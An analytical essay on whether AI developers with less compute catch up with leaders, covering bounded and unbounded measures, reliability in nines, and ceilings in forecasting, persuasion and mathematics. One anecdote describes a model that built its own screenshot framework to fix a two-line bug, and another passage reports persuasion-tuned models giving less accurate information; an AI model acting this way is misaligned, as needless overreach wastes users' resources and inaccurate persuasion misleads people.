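Most AI users pay someone to run a finished model instead of training their own. Gundlach and colleagues expect much faster convergence for these users, and give the example of one who can spend one cent per million tokens. The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size, so how quickly this user catches up depends on how fast the largest affordable model grows.

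They assume that the price of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest of several estimates by Cottier and colleagues (2025). They treat this as a ninefold yearly increase in the effective model size the user can afford. A developer who trains efficiently increases the amount of training text in proportion to the model's size, so training compute grows with the square of size, and a model nine times as large takes 81 times the compute. With the 2.8-fold gain from better training algorithms, the user's model improves as if its training compute grew 227-fold a year, against 14-fold for the leader. The gap shrinks to zero once the user can afford to run the leader's best model.

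Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge some double counting, since part of the fall in price already reflects better training. But the conclusion has a wide margin for error, because the user gains on the leader as long as affordable size grows by more than √5, or about 2.2-fold, a year.

Later price data are more mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied token prices by the number of tokens models used on each benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year, so ninefold is plausible. But over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, partly because they reasoned at much greater length before answering.

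On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, log-odds at a fixed cost rose only about half as fast as they did without a cost limit. A user with a fixed budget therefore gets a better model every year, but that model falls further behind in log-odds compared with the best one available at any cost. The score gap closes only once both models approach the ceiling. The difference in growth rates was much smaller on competition mathematics and software engineering.

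Gundlach and colleagues' 2025 model of meek users leaves out long reasoning. They argue that including it wouldn't change the outcome if extra run-time compute acts like a multiplier on training compute, because run-time compute would then have the same diminishing returns.

### Fixed prices and fixed sizes in the data

Gundlach and colleagues compared these predictions with scores on a public leaderboard, Artificial Analysis. They took the best MMLU-Pro score of any model and subtracted the best score among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap was largest in 2023 and 2024 and then narrowed considerably, in line with the model of fixed running costs.

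The training model did less well. Gundlach and colleagues had no good estimates of training compute, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute and compared models of a fixed size. The gap between these models and the best ones looked constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. A growing gap needn't contradict the theory yet, because they estimate that models with 7 billion parameters were last at the frontier around 2023, which would put the predicted peak in the gap around 2027.

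A fixed model size is also a poor substitute for a fixed training budget, because developers have trained small models on more and more text, or on the outputs of larger models. The comparison covers only open-weight models, since most companies don't publish the size of their proprietary ones.

Zhang and colleagues have newer data on small models, running to March 2026. They estimated the top score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach at the beginning and end of their data. The estimate rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

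Small models have caught up with larger ones on MATH because scores there are close to the ceiling, but larger models still have a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro. The log-odds advantage of size is actually greater on MATH, at 0.76 per unit of log size compared with 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. If these are natural logarithms, a model ten times larger would score about 99% on MATH, 5 points more than the small model, and 76% on MMLU-Pro, 24 points more.

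### What if the target moves?

Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to the fixed distribution of human text. Predicting this text requires a limited number of skills, and models learn increasingly rare ones as they grow. A rare skill can be important yet barely affect the average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and the follower gives those tokens a seventh of the probability that the leader does. The follower's average loss is only 0.002 higher, although it is much worse at arithmetic.

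They are also unsure whether their result applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which is training text that AI models generate. Developers can use these methods to teach models skills that human text doesn't contain, so two developers may no longer approach the same floor.

Reinforcement learning has diminishing returns of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how performance on mathematics problems rises with this kind of training. For a fixed model and fixed training problems, the success rate followed the curve

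success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which a model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness. When they fitted this to the first half of a run lasting 100,000 GPU-hours, it closely predicted the second half.

But the ceiling A varied between training runs. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. A much larger model had a much higher ceiling than one with 8 billion parameters, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

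A follower with a smaller model may therefore level off below the leader. In the logistic and loss examples, both developers approach the same limit, so the gap goes to zero. If their limits differ, the gap shrinks only to that difference, however much reinforcement learning the follower adds. Fogelson and colleagues later proved that any bounded measure produces convergence, but they assumed that both developers follow the same curve.

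To raise its own limit, the follower has to go back to pretraining and improve the underlying model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during reinforcement learning. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

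These models are tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that a lead in pretraining can carry over into reinforcement learning and grow there for a while. Cheaper chips and shared algorithms still improve the follower's underlying model every year. So on a test with a maximum score, unequal limits may only delay convergence, unless the leader also finds new training methods that the follower can't copy.

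## Why can the same two models converge on one measure and not on another?

In the flat-budget example, the follower closes in on the leader in training loss while falling further behind in log compute every year. Fogelson and colleagues classified measures by whether the gap shrinks or grows, and found that this depends only on how a measure responds to compute at very high levels.

They treat a measure as a curve P(C), which gives the performance a developer gets from effective compute C. The curve has to be smooth, and it may never fall as compute rises. (If more compute made a model worse, the developer could keep using the old one.) As in the flat-budget example, both developers start with compute C₀, the follower's grows by a factor a each year, and the leader's grows by a larger factor b. A measure is meek if the gap

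P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀)

goes to zero as the years t pass, for every starting point and every pair of growth factors with b > a > 1. Any other measure is mighty. The gap on a mighty measure doesn't have to widen. It only has to persist.

### Bounded measures

Every bounded measure is meek. Suppose performance can never exceed some limit, and let M be the lowest such limit. Because M is the lowest limit, some amount of compute C* brings performance within a small margin of it, say 0.1 points. The follower's compute grows every year, so it eventually reaches C*, and the leader got there earlier. From then on both developers are between M − 0.1 and M, so the gap can't be more than 0.1. The same argument works for any smaller margin, so the gap goes to zero.

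The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the curve or on how much faster the leader grows. This makes the theorem very general, but it also means the theorem can't predict when the follower will catch up.

### Unbounded measures

Without a limit, everything depends on how slowly the curve rises. The follower's compute in year t equals the leader's compute in year ρt, where

ρ = log a / log b.

With the growth factors that Gundlach and colleagues used, ρ is 0.52, so in year 20 the follower is where the leader was in year 10.4. The gap is therefore the progress the leader has made in roughly the second half of the time since the two were level.

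For that progress to shrink to nothing, the leader has to gain less and less with each doubling of the elapsed time. A measure that gains the same amount with each doubling is a logarithm of time. Since log C rises in a straight line over time, a logarithm of time is, in terms of compute, log log C. On this measure the gap settles at

log(log b / log a) = log(2.64 / 1.37) = 0.66.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded measure is meek exactly when it grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C) / log log C goes to zero. The proof assumes that the slope of P against log log C eventually moves in only one direction. This excludes curves that keep alternating between plateaus and jumps, on which a gap could close and reopen forever.

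A measure can hardly grow more slowly than log log C without stopping altogether. Raising C from 10^6 to 10^30 operations multiplies log C by five but adds only 1.6 to log log C, and adding another 1.6 would mean raising C to 10^150. Most of the common measures that Fogelson and colleagues surveyed were either bounded or rose at least as fast as log C, so in practice the first question about a measure is whether it has a limit.

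The classification doesn't require exponential growth. If the two budgets grow as powers of time, t^a and t^b, the developers pass through the same pairs of compute levels at later dates, so the same measures are meek.

### A fixed compute ratio

These theorems are about budgets that drift apart. A follower that keeps a fixed fraction of the leader's compute faces an easier condition. If the leader has r times the follower's compute, they are separated by a distance of log r on a logarithmic compute axis, so

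gap = P(rC) − P(C) = (average slope of P against log C between them) × log r.

The distance between the two models in log compute never grows, so the capability gap shrinks to zero if the slope does, even if capability rises forever. If the slope levels off at a positive value s, the gap approaches s log r. Under logarithmic returns, the slope is s from the start, so the gap is always s log r.

When the budgets drift apart, the distance between the developers grows by log(b/a) every year. The slope then has to fall faster than 1/log C to make up for it. Three unbounded curves show the difference:

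| Capability rises with | Gap at a fixed compute ratio | Gap when the leader's compute grows faster |
|---|---|---|
| log C | Constant | Grows without limit, in proportion to t |
| √(log C) | Shrinks to zero | Grows without limit, in proportion to √t |
| log log C | Shrinks to zero | Settles at a constant |

On the middle curve, a follower whose budget keeps pace with the leader's catches up, while one with a flat budget falls further and further behind. Whether followers catch up therefore depends on how their budgets grow relative to the leader's, as well as on diminishing returns.

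A gap can also shrink to zero too slowly to matter much in practice. Suppose the follower has 10^24 operations and the leader 10^25, and this ratio stays fixed. The follower would need roughly 10^97 operations to halve the gap on √(log C) and roughly 10^48 to halve it on log log C. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, that would take about 50 and 17 years respectively. The gap in training loss would halve in about 16 months. All three gaps shrink to zero in the limit, but only the training-loss gap would do so fast enough to matter to a company or a government.

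### From accuracy to nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, one that succeeds 99% of the time has two, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. If ε is the error rate, the number of nines is log₁₀(1/ε), and each additional nine means a tenth as many failures.

Fogelson and colleagues derive how nines depend on compute by extending an argument of Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. Those three wanted to know why large models seemed to acquire some abilities suddenly, and they traced the effect to the metrics that researchers had chosen, as Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported. The argument starts from the fact that an answer of T tokens is right only if every token is right. Reducible loss L is roughly −log p, where p is the chance of getting one token right, so p = e^(−L). If the tokens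 are independent,

accuracy = p^T = e^(−LT).

Since L = A × C^(−α), and e^(−x) is close to 1 − x when errors are rare, the error rate is

ε ≈ LT = AT × C^(−α),

and taking logarithms gives

log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − log(AT).

The number of nines therefore rises in a straight line with log compute. Longer answers lower the line but don't change its slope. Two models can converge on accuracy because it has a limit of 100%, but not on the number of nines, which has no limit, even though each measure can be calculated from the other.

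The line is shallow, so halving the error rate takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, or roughly 90 times at the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the original data from a published chart and found that the Chinchilla team's fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected exponent of 0.178, used earlier, lowers the figure to about 49. An extra nine, which is a tenfold cut in the error rate, takes 2.8 million times the compute with the first exponent and about 400,000 times with the second.

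In the next table, the leader always has ten times the follower's compute, so the follower fails 1.43 times as often, which is also the ratio of their reducible losses. Both developers have 2.8 million times as much compute in each row as in the row above.

| Follower's accuracy | Leader's accuracy | Gap in accuracy | Gap in nines | Gap in tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 3 points | 0.155 | 4.3 |
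| 99% | 99.3% | 0.3 points | 0.155 | 43 |
| 99.9% | 99.93% | 0.03 points | 0.155 | 430 |

The last column is the difference in 1/ε, the average number of tasks per failure. The same pair of error rates shows the follower catching up in accuracy, staying equally far behind in nines and falling further behind in tasks per failure. If the leader's spending also grows 3.57-fold a year while the follower's stays flat, their accuracies still converge, but the ratio of the follower's failure rate to the leader's rises by 22% a year.

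### How well does the formula fit?

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested the same curve directly in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing, and fitted −log(accuracy) = A/C^α to 12 benchmarks. Curves fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations predicted accuracy at up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2 percentage points.

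That is good support for the shape, but weaker support for the 90-fold figure. Each benchmark had its own exponent, and errors on a given task may fall faster or more slowly than training loss. Accuracy on the easiest benchmark was only a little over 90%, so any claim about accuracy much above that is an extrapolation.

A more serious problem is that some errors may never go away. Krajewski and colleagues assume that perfect accuracy is possible, though they note that benchmarks contain ambiguous and mislabelled questions, and they offer a version of the formula with a lower ceiling. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) includes a constant for errors that compute can't remove:

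−log(pass rate) = E₀ + K/C^α.

If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, accuracy stops at 97% and the number of nines stops at about 1.5, so nines are also bounded and therefore meek. In that paper's fits, the constant disappears when a model gets enough attempts at each problem, so the constant can depend on the test's rules as well as its questions.

Curve-fitting may not reveal which case applies. *Universal scaling law* (2026) compares two descriptions of scores on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose a sensible ending for a passage. One is a power law in the log-odds, and the other is an S-shaped curve in accuracy with an adjustable ceiling. The two curves look much alike over the range of the data.

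### Choosing a scale by what people value

Converting a score to another scale, such as accuracy to nines (99.9% is three nines), never changes which model is ahead. It doesn't change the lag either, because the leader passed the follower's current level on the same date on both scales. But it can change whether the gap closes. A finding that followers are converging therefore depends partly on the scale, and on a bounded scale eventual convergence was certain before anyone tested a model.

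Which gap matters depends on what the user wants, and the theorems don't determine that. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. The first checks the agent's code every few hours of work and wants as much of it as possible to be right. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the leader's model will eventually be hardly worth paying extra for. The second wants the agent to handle the longest task it can at a tolerable error rate. Task length has no obvious maximum, so a bigger model may always be worth something.

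Sometimes simple accounting determines the right scale. Suppose a company processes a million invoices a year and loses $50 on each one its AI gets wrong. In the first row of the table above, the leader's model saves it $1.5 million a year compared with the follower's. In the second row it saves $150,000, and in the third $15,000. The leader's lead in nines stays constant, but it is worth less and less to this company because its losses are proportional to the error rate. A company that wants to leave a system unattended until something breaks would instead look at tasks per failure, where the leader's advantage grows.

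The harm from each error can also change. Fogelson and colleagues consider tests of how often a model misbehaves, and suppose that each incident does more harm every year because models become more powerful. If misbehaviour fell with compute as fast as training loss does (an optimistic assumption), the growth factors from the flat-budget example would cut the follower's rate by 19% a year and the leader's by 34%. If the harm per incident also rose by 30% a year for both, the follower's expected harm would rise by 5% a year and the leader's would fall by 14%, even though the difference between their rates of misbehaviour would go to zero.

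A regulator may care about whether a model passes a fixed threshold, such as reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability. In that case it makes little difference whether the underlying measure is meek or mighty, because the access effect means that the follower eventually passes any level the leader has passed. With ρ at 0.52, if the leader crosses a threshold five years after the two were level, the follower crosses it between years nine and ten. Other aspects of misuse, such as how many targets an attacker can hit, have no such threshold.

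### Evidence from buyers

Buyers' choices give some indication of what they value. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated demand on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. They measured capability on a latent scale built from many benchmarks. At equal prices, a model one standard deviation more capable had about 15 times the market share. The factor was about 20 for programming and about 1.7 for trivia, though the trivia estimate is not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

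Programmers on OpenRouter evidently still want more capability, while people asking trivia questions may already have enough. If latent capability is linear in log compute, as the ECI data suggest, the programmers are choosing models along a very wide scale of capability. But market share exaggerates differences in value. If two models cost the same, a buyer may pick the slightly better one every time, so a 15-fold difference in share could reflect a small difference in benefit. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch. The same study found that the effect of one standard deviation fell from about 24-fold before May 2025 to about 13-fold afterwards, as usage concentrated on a few leading models that differed little in capability.

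Even two latent scales can rank models almost identically but space them differently, and any claim of convergence is about that spacing. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a latent scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI gets cheaper at constant quality. Removing six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. Yet under two of three ways of handling measurement error, the removal roughly halved the part of the price fall that came from rising capability. Under the third, the change was smaller and uncertain.

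### How long can the gap widen first?

On a bounded measure, two developers who start level also end level, so any gap between them has to grow before it can shrink. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with data from METR, a research organisation that rates tasks by how long they take a person. They start both developers at GPT-4 in March 2023 and assume that the length of task the leader completes half the time doubles every seven months. The follower retraces the same path at 0.55 times the speed, a figure based on slightly different growth estimates from those of Gundlach and colleagues. Their published code implies these gaps in success rate:

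| Task takes a person | Largest gap | Date of largest gap | Gap falls below 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 points | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| 1 hour | 34 points | Autumn 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| 4 hours | 47 points | End of 2027 | Late 2032 |

Fogelson and colleagues describe these as stylized estimates, not forecasts. As with the peak in training loss, the dates would be earlier if shared progress were faster and later if algorithms were kept secret.

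The leader's spending might also stop outgrowing the follower's. Spending can keep growing only if revenue keeps up, and Fogelson and colleagues note that revenue might also have a limit. If customers stop paying more for better models, the compute gap could shrink along with the capability gap. They therefore consider revenue an especially important measure of AI capability.

In this example, all three success rates are bounded and all three gaps eventually close. But a researcher who tested both developers' models in December 2026 would find the gap shrinking on four-minute tasks, nearly flat on one-hour tasks and widening on four-hour tasks.

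## Where do performance ceilings come from?

Developers with unequal compute are sure to end up level only on a measure that has a limit, so it matters where limits come from. Some come from mistakes in a test and disappear once someone corrects the mistakes. Others come from chance, mathematics, the audience an AI system is trying to persuade, or users who don't need anything better. Some limits are more firmly established than others, and reaching a limit does not always mean that a follower has really caught up.

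### Mistakes in the test

In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues had experts re-check 5,700 questions from MMLU, 100 from each of its 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, they estimated that 6.49% of the exam's questions contain an error. Some questions have the wrong answer in the key, some have several right answers or none, and some are too unclear to answer. The experts found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

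A model that answered every sound question correctly and got no credit for the faulty ones would score 93.5%. The real ceiling is a little higher, because a model can sometimes pick the expected answer to a badly worded question. A model trained on the answer key could even reproduce its wrong answers.

This kind of ceiling is the easiest to raise. Gema and colleagues published corrected labels, and on a fully corrected exam the limit is 100%. The faults also do little by themselves to narrow the gap between developers. If a leader and a follower both lose the same 6.49% of questions to faults, a gap of 20 points on the sound questions becomes 18.7 points on the whole exam. The rest of the gap closes only as both developers approach a perfect score on the sound questions.

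### Unpredictable text

Chance in what a model is trying to predict limits its performance, and correcting the test can't remove it. The standard example is the floor under training loss. If the floor is 1.7, the Chinchilla estimate, even a perfect predictor would on average be as unsure of the next token as if choosing among e^1.7 ≈ 5.5 equally likely tokens. At the re-analysed estimate of 1.82, the equivalent number of tokens is 6.2.

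The height of this floor is uncertain because researchers extrapolate it from models that are still well above it. The two estimates come from the same experiments but differ by 0.12, more than the gap of 0.087 between the leader and the follower in the earlier example. In 1951, Claude Shannon tried a more direct method, having people guess the next letter of a passage, but he could only narrow the information in English to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

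A model can also stop improving well above the true floor. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2017 proposal by Joel Hestness and colleagues that accuracy levels off once a model with a fixed design has extracted everything relevant from a fixed training set. Hestness's team saw this only in a simplified experiment and thought most applications were far from this ceiling. A leader could get past it with better data or a better design, but no developer can remove the randomness of the text itself.

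### Forecasting

Chance also limits forecasters. Researchers usually grade a forecast by its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is unavoidable because even someone who knew the event's exact chance would get this score on average. For an event with a 70% chance, it is 0.21. The second term is the forecaster's own error. A leader who says 68% has an expected score of 0.2104 and a follower who says 60% has 0.22, so their expected scores are close even though the leader's forecast is much better.

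In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some error is unavoidable and that trained people are already close to the limit it sets in many areas. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, particularly when the trained people work in teams with simple automated tools. If they are right, followers will catch up with the leader in such areas at roughly the level of the best human experts, because almost no further improvement is possible.

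ForecastBench is the most closely watched test of the forecasting claim. AI systems estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have had access to the answers. Half the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates the other half from databases of things like share prices. The benchmark compares the AI systems with superforecasters, people who have an outstanding record of predicting world events.

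Superforecasters were clearly ahead of language models until recently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, while the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, or about a year of progress, and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

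In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, a few months earlier than expected. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits a question into sub-questions, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data provide no good reason to think they differ. It was also the first AI system to rank above them on the market questions.

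That lead was small. On 11 August, Cassi scored 76.6 on the market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data. Epoch AI explains that 100 is a perfect score on this scale and 50 is an uninformed guess. Forecasters see a recent market price along with each question, and anyone who submitted that price would have scored 70.9. A forecaster with no skill could therefore gain most of the points between 50 and 76 by copying the price.

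Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters made their predictions only once, in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Only 57 of the market questions the superforecasters answered have resolved, by Dominus's count, and none of those overlap with the questions the AI systems answered. The benchmark adjusts for difficulty, but the superforecasters' published score fell by 4.7 points in four months even though none of their forecasts changed, so a one-point lead on this scale doesn't mean much.

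A live contest avoids these problems. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals were ahead by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but four of the professionals individually outscored every bot.

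In a separate competition, the summer Metaculus Cup, a bot was in first place on 20 August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete with them. De Neufville has been working with an AI forecasting company.

AI has reached the level of the best human forecasters without clearly passing it. We would expect this if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the ceiling, but also if AI were on its way past the experts, since it would have to match them first. The bots' improvement from spring to summer was not statistically significant, but two seasons so close together aren't enough to show that progress has stopped.

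One reason to expect that a system could do somewhat better than the experts is that the limit on accuracy depends on what a forecaster knows. Across 3,175 questions, Dominus found an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.0843 for the market prices that forecasters saw and 0.0767 for the prices ten days later. Ten days of news had reduced the error by 9%, and a system that gathers more of the available information might reduce it further in the same way.

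Experts also still make avoidable mistakes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI had done so by November. One surprise is weak evidence of bias, but a bias in the same direction every year belongs to the second term of the formula, because anyone who corrected for it would score better. Experts who spoke to Alexander also thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

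Small companies can already compete in forecasting. Cassi ranks ahead of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, which train their own frontier models, and Alexander estimates that general-purpose models trail the specialized systems by about six months. These results show how much careful searching and combining can add, but the small companies build on other developers' models, so a follower using only a model it had trained itself might not do as well.

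### Persuasion

The limit on persuasion may come from the audience. Some people will still disagree after hearing every relevant argument, and a better model can't do much to change their minds.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could change people's opinions on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 participants. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect on opinions. Further training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%.

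A developer can therefore make up for a lack of compute fairly cheaply. If a model shifts opinions by 8 points, a 51% improvement adds about 4 points, as much as a 300-fold increase in compute would. These methods worked largely by getting models to supply more information, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods also made the information less accurate.

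These results don't show a ceiling, however. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of compute, so if their methods were equal, a leader with ten times the follower's compute would stay 1.6 points more persuasive as both scaled up within the range of the experiments.

The best evidence that trained people are not near the limit is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British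 fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The experts then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. They still lost, and tied only when the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and human-length messages. So the experts reached the limit of their own speed before any limit in these audiences, who would still have responded to more information than a person can type.

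This is strong evidence against the idea that skilled persuaders have little room to improve, at least in written conversation. It doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction is about getting people to act against their own interests. Giving to a children's charity costs donors money, but most presumably approve of their donation afterwards. The canvassers also couldn't use their voices or faces in text. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. That is close to fair for written persuasion, but still premature for forecasting as of December 2026.

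A follower could copy much of this advantage, because a small model can also produce a lot of text quickly. There could still be a higher ceiling, perhaps at the point where people stop reading. The 2026 experiments compared AI with people, but finding where AI systems level off would require comparing strong models with weak ones.

### A proven optimum

Some games have a performance ceiling because nobody can improve on perfect play. In mathematics, researchers can sometimes prove exactly where a limit lies. A recent example concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training an AI model.

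A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the textbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The result has n² entries, so the exponent can't be less than 2 (*New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal*, Quanta Magazine, 2024). Many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2.

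The lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that this exponent is achievable, and several researchers soon proved it in other ways. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presented a concrete method within the month. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

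Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the second proof, which works by contradiction. If an algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, someone could use it repeatedly to compress networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. The networks would eventually become smaller than a separate proof shows is possible, so the algorithm can't exist. OpenAI also formalized the value of the exponent in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof.

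This is the firmest ceiling here. A leader with a million times the compute can't find a lower exponent, and any follower can use the published method. But the ceiling applies only to how fast the work grows as matrices become very large. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the theorem implies that any method needs at least 2.8 million multiplications or divisions, while the textbook method uses a billion. A much faster practical method may still exist between those numbers, and a leader could find it first.

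The history also shows how hard it is to recognise a ceiling without a proof. From 1990 to 2024, the best known exponent fell only from 2.376 to 2.371. An observer could reasonably have concluded that the limit was near 2.37, while many specialists believed it was 2, and both would have been wrong. Even after the October result, 9/4 might not have been the limit. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had shown that the kind of argument used to reach it could go no lower, but a different approach might still have done so. When human experts stop improving at some other task, they too may have reached the limit of their methods long before the limit of the task.

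### Good enough

The new exponent changes little in practical computing. Even before a task reaches its performance ceiling, where nobody can do it better, it can reach a ceiling on value, where improvement is still possible but wouldn't be useful.

Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled application that recognises a fixed set of commands. A better speech model would recognise more rare words, but the application never needs them. A leader whose model recognises ten times as many words as the follower's therefore has no advantage in this product. Similarly, a weak language model in a content filter may already catch most harmful phrases, so a stronger one adds little.

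Handwritten digit recognition, an example from Pilz and colleagues, comes close to both kinds of ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and they call further progress insignificant. Whether it is insignificant depends on the use. If errors are independent, a system that reads 99% of digits correctly gets a ten-digit account number right only about 90% of the time. At 99.9% per digit, it gets about 99% of account numbers right. A bank might well pay for that improvement, even though it adds less than one percentage point to digit accuracy.

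Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, suggests that language models may be approaching a ceiling on their value for many everyday jobs, and compares them to airliners. In the 1960s, after years of steady gains in speed, many people expected planes to keep getting faster. Sixty years later, airliners still largely resemble the Boeing 747 of that era, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the extra cost and noise.

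Raffel describes a programmer who asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small visual bug. The model built its own framework for running the program and taking screenshots, then fixed the bug by changing two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. Developers also report that small open-weight models running on consumer hardware are now useful coding agents that approach the best closed models of late 2025.

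These are anecdotes, and buyers' behaviour is mixed evidence, as the contrast between programmers and trivia users on OpenRouter showed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in an older report that users often download mid-sized models even when the same developer offers a larger one for free. But larger models cost more to run, so these users may be trying to save money on hardware.

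Cost is also a large part of why airliners stopped getting faster. Most passengers would take a faster flight at the same price, so speed still had value, but it cost too much. A CSET report projected a similar problem for AI-written programs, where raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would bring it to only 80%, and a trillion to 90%. Few customers would pay for the last ten points at that price. Yet record pass rates were already higher than those figures when the report came out, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

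Cheaper computing can therefore raise a ceiling that comes from cost. Raffel cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an improvement that today costs ten times what it is worth would be worth buying in a little over two years. Lower costs wouldn't raise the ceiling for the voice-controlled application, because its users wouldn't benefit from a larger vocabulary even if it were free.

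With either kind of ceiling, a buyer may find a follower's product as useful as the leader's. A leader who has reached the limit of a task has nothing better to offer anyone, but one whose speech model is more accurate than voice commands require could still sell it for medical dictation, where rare words matter.

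## Does a saturated benchmark show that followers have caught up?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to its ceiling that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. A follower that reaches this point has caught up on the tasks in that test. It may still be far behind on harder tasks, and the saturated test can't measure that gap.

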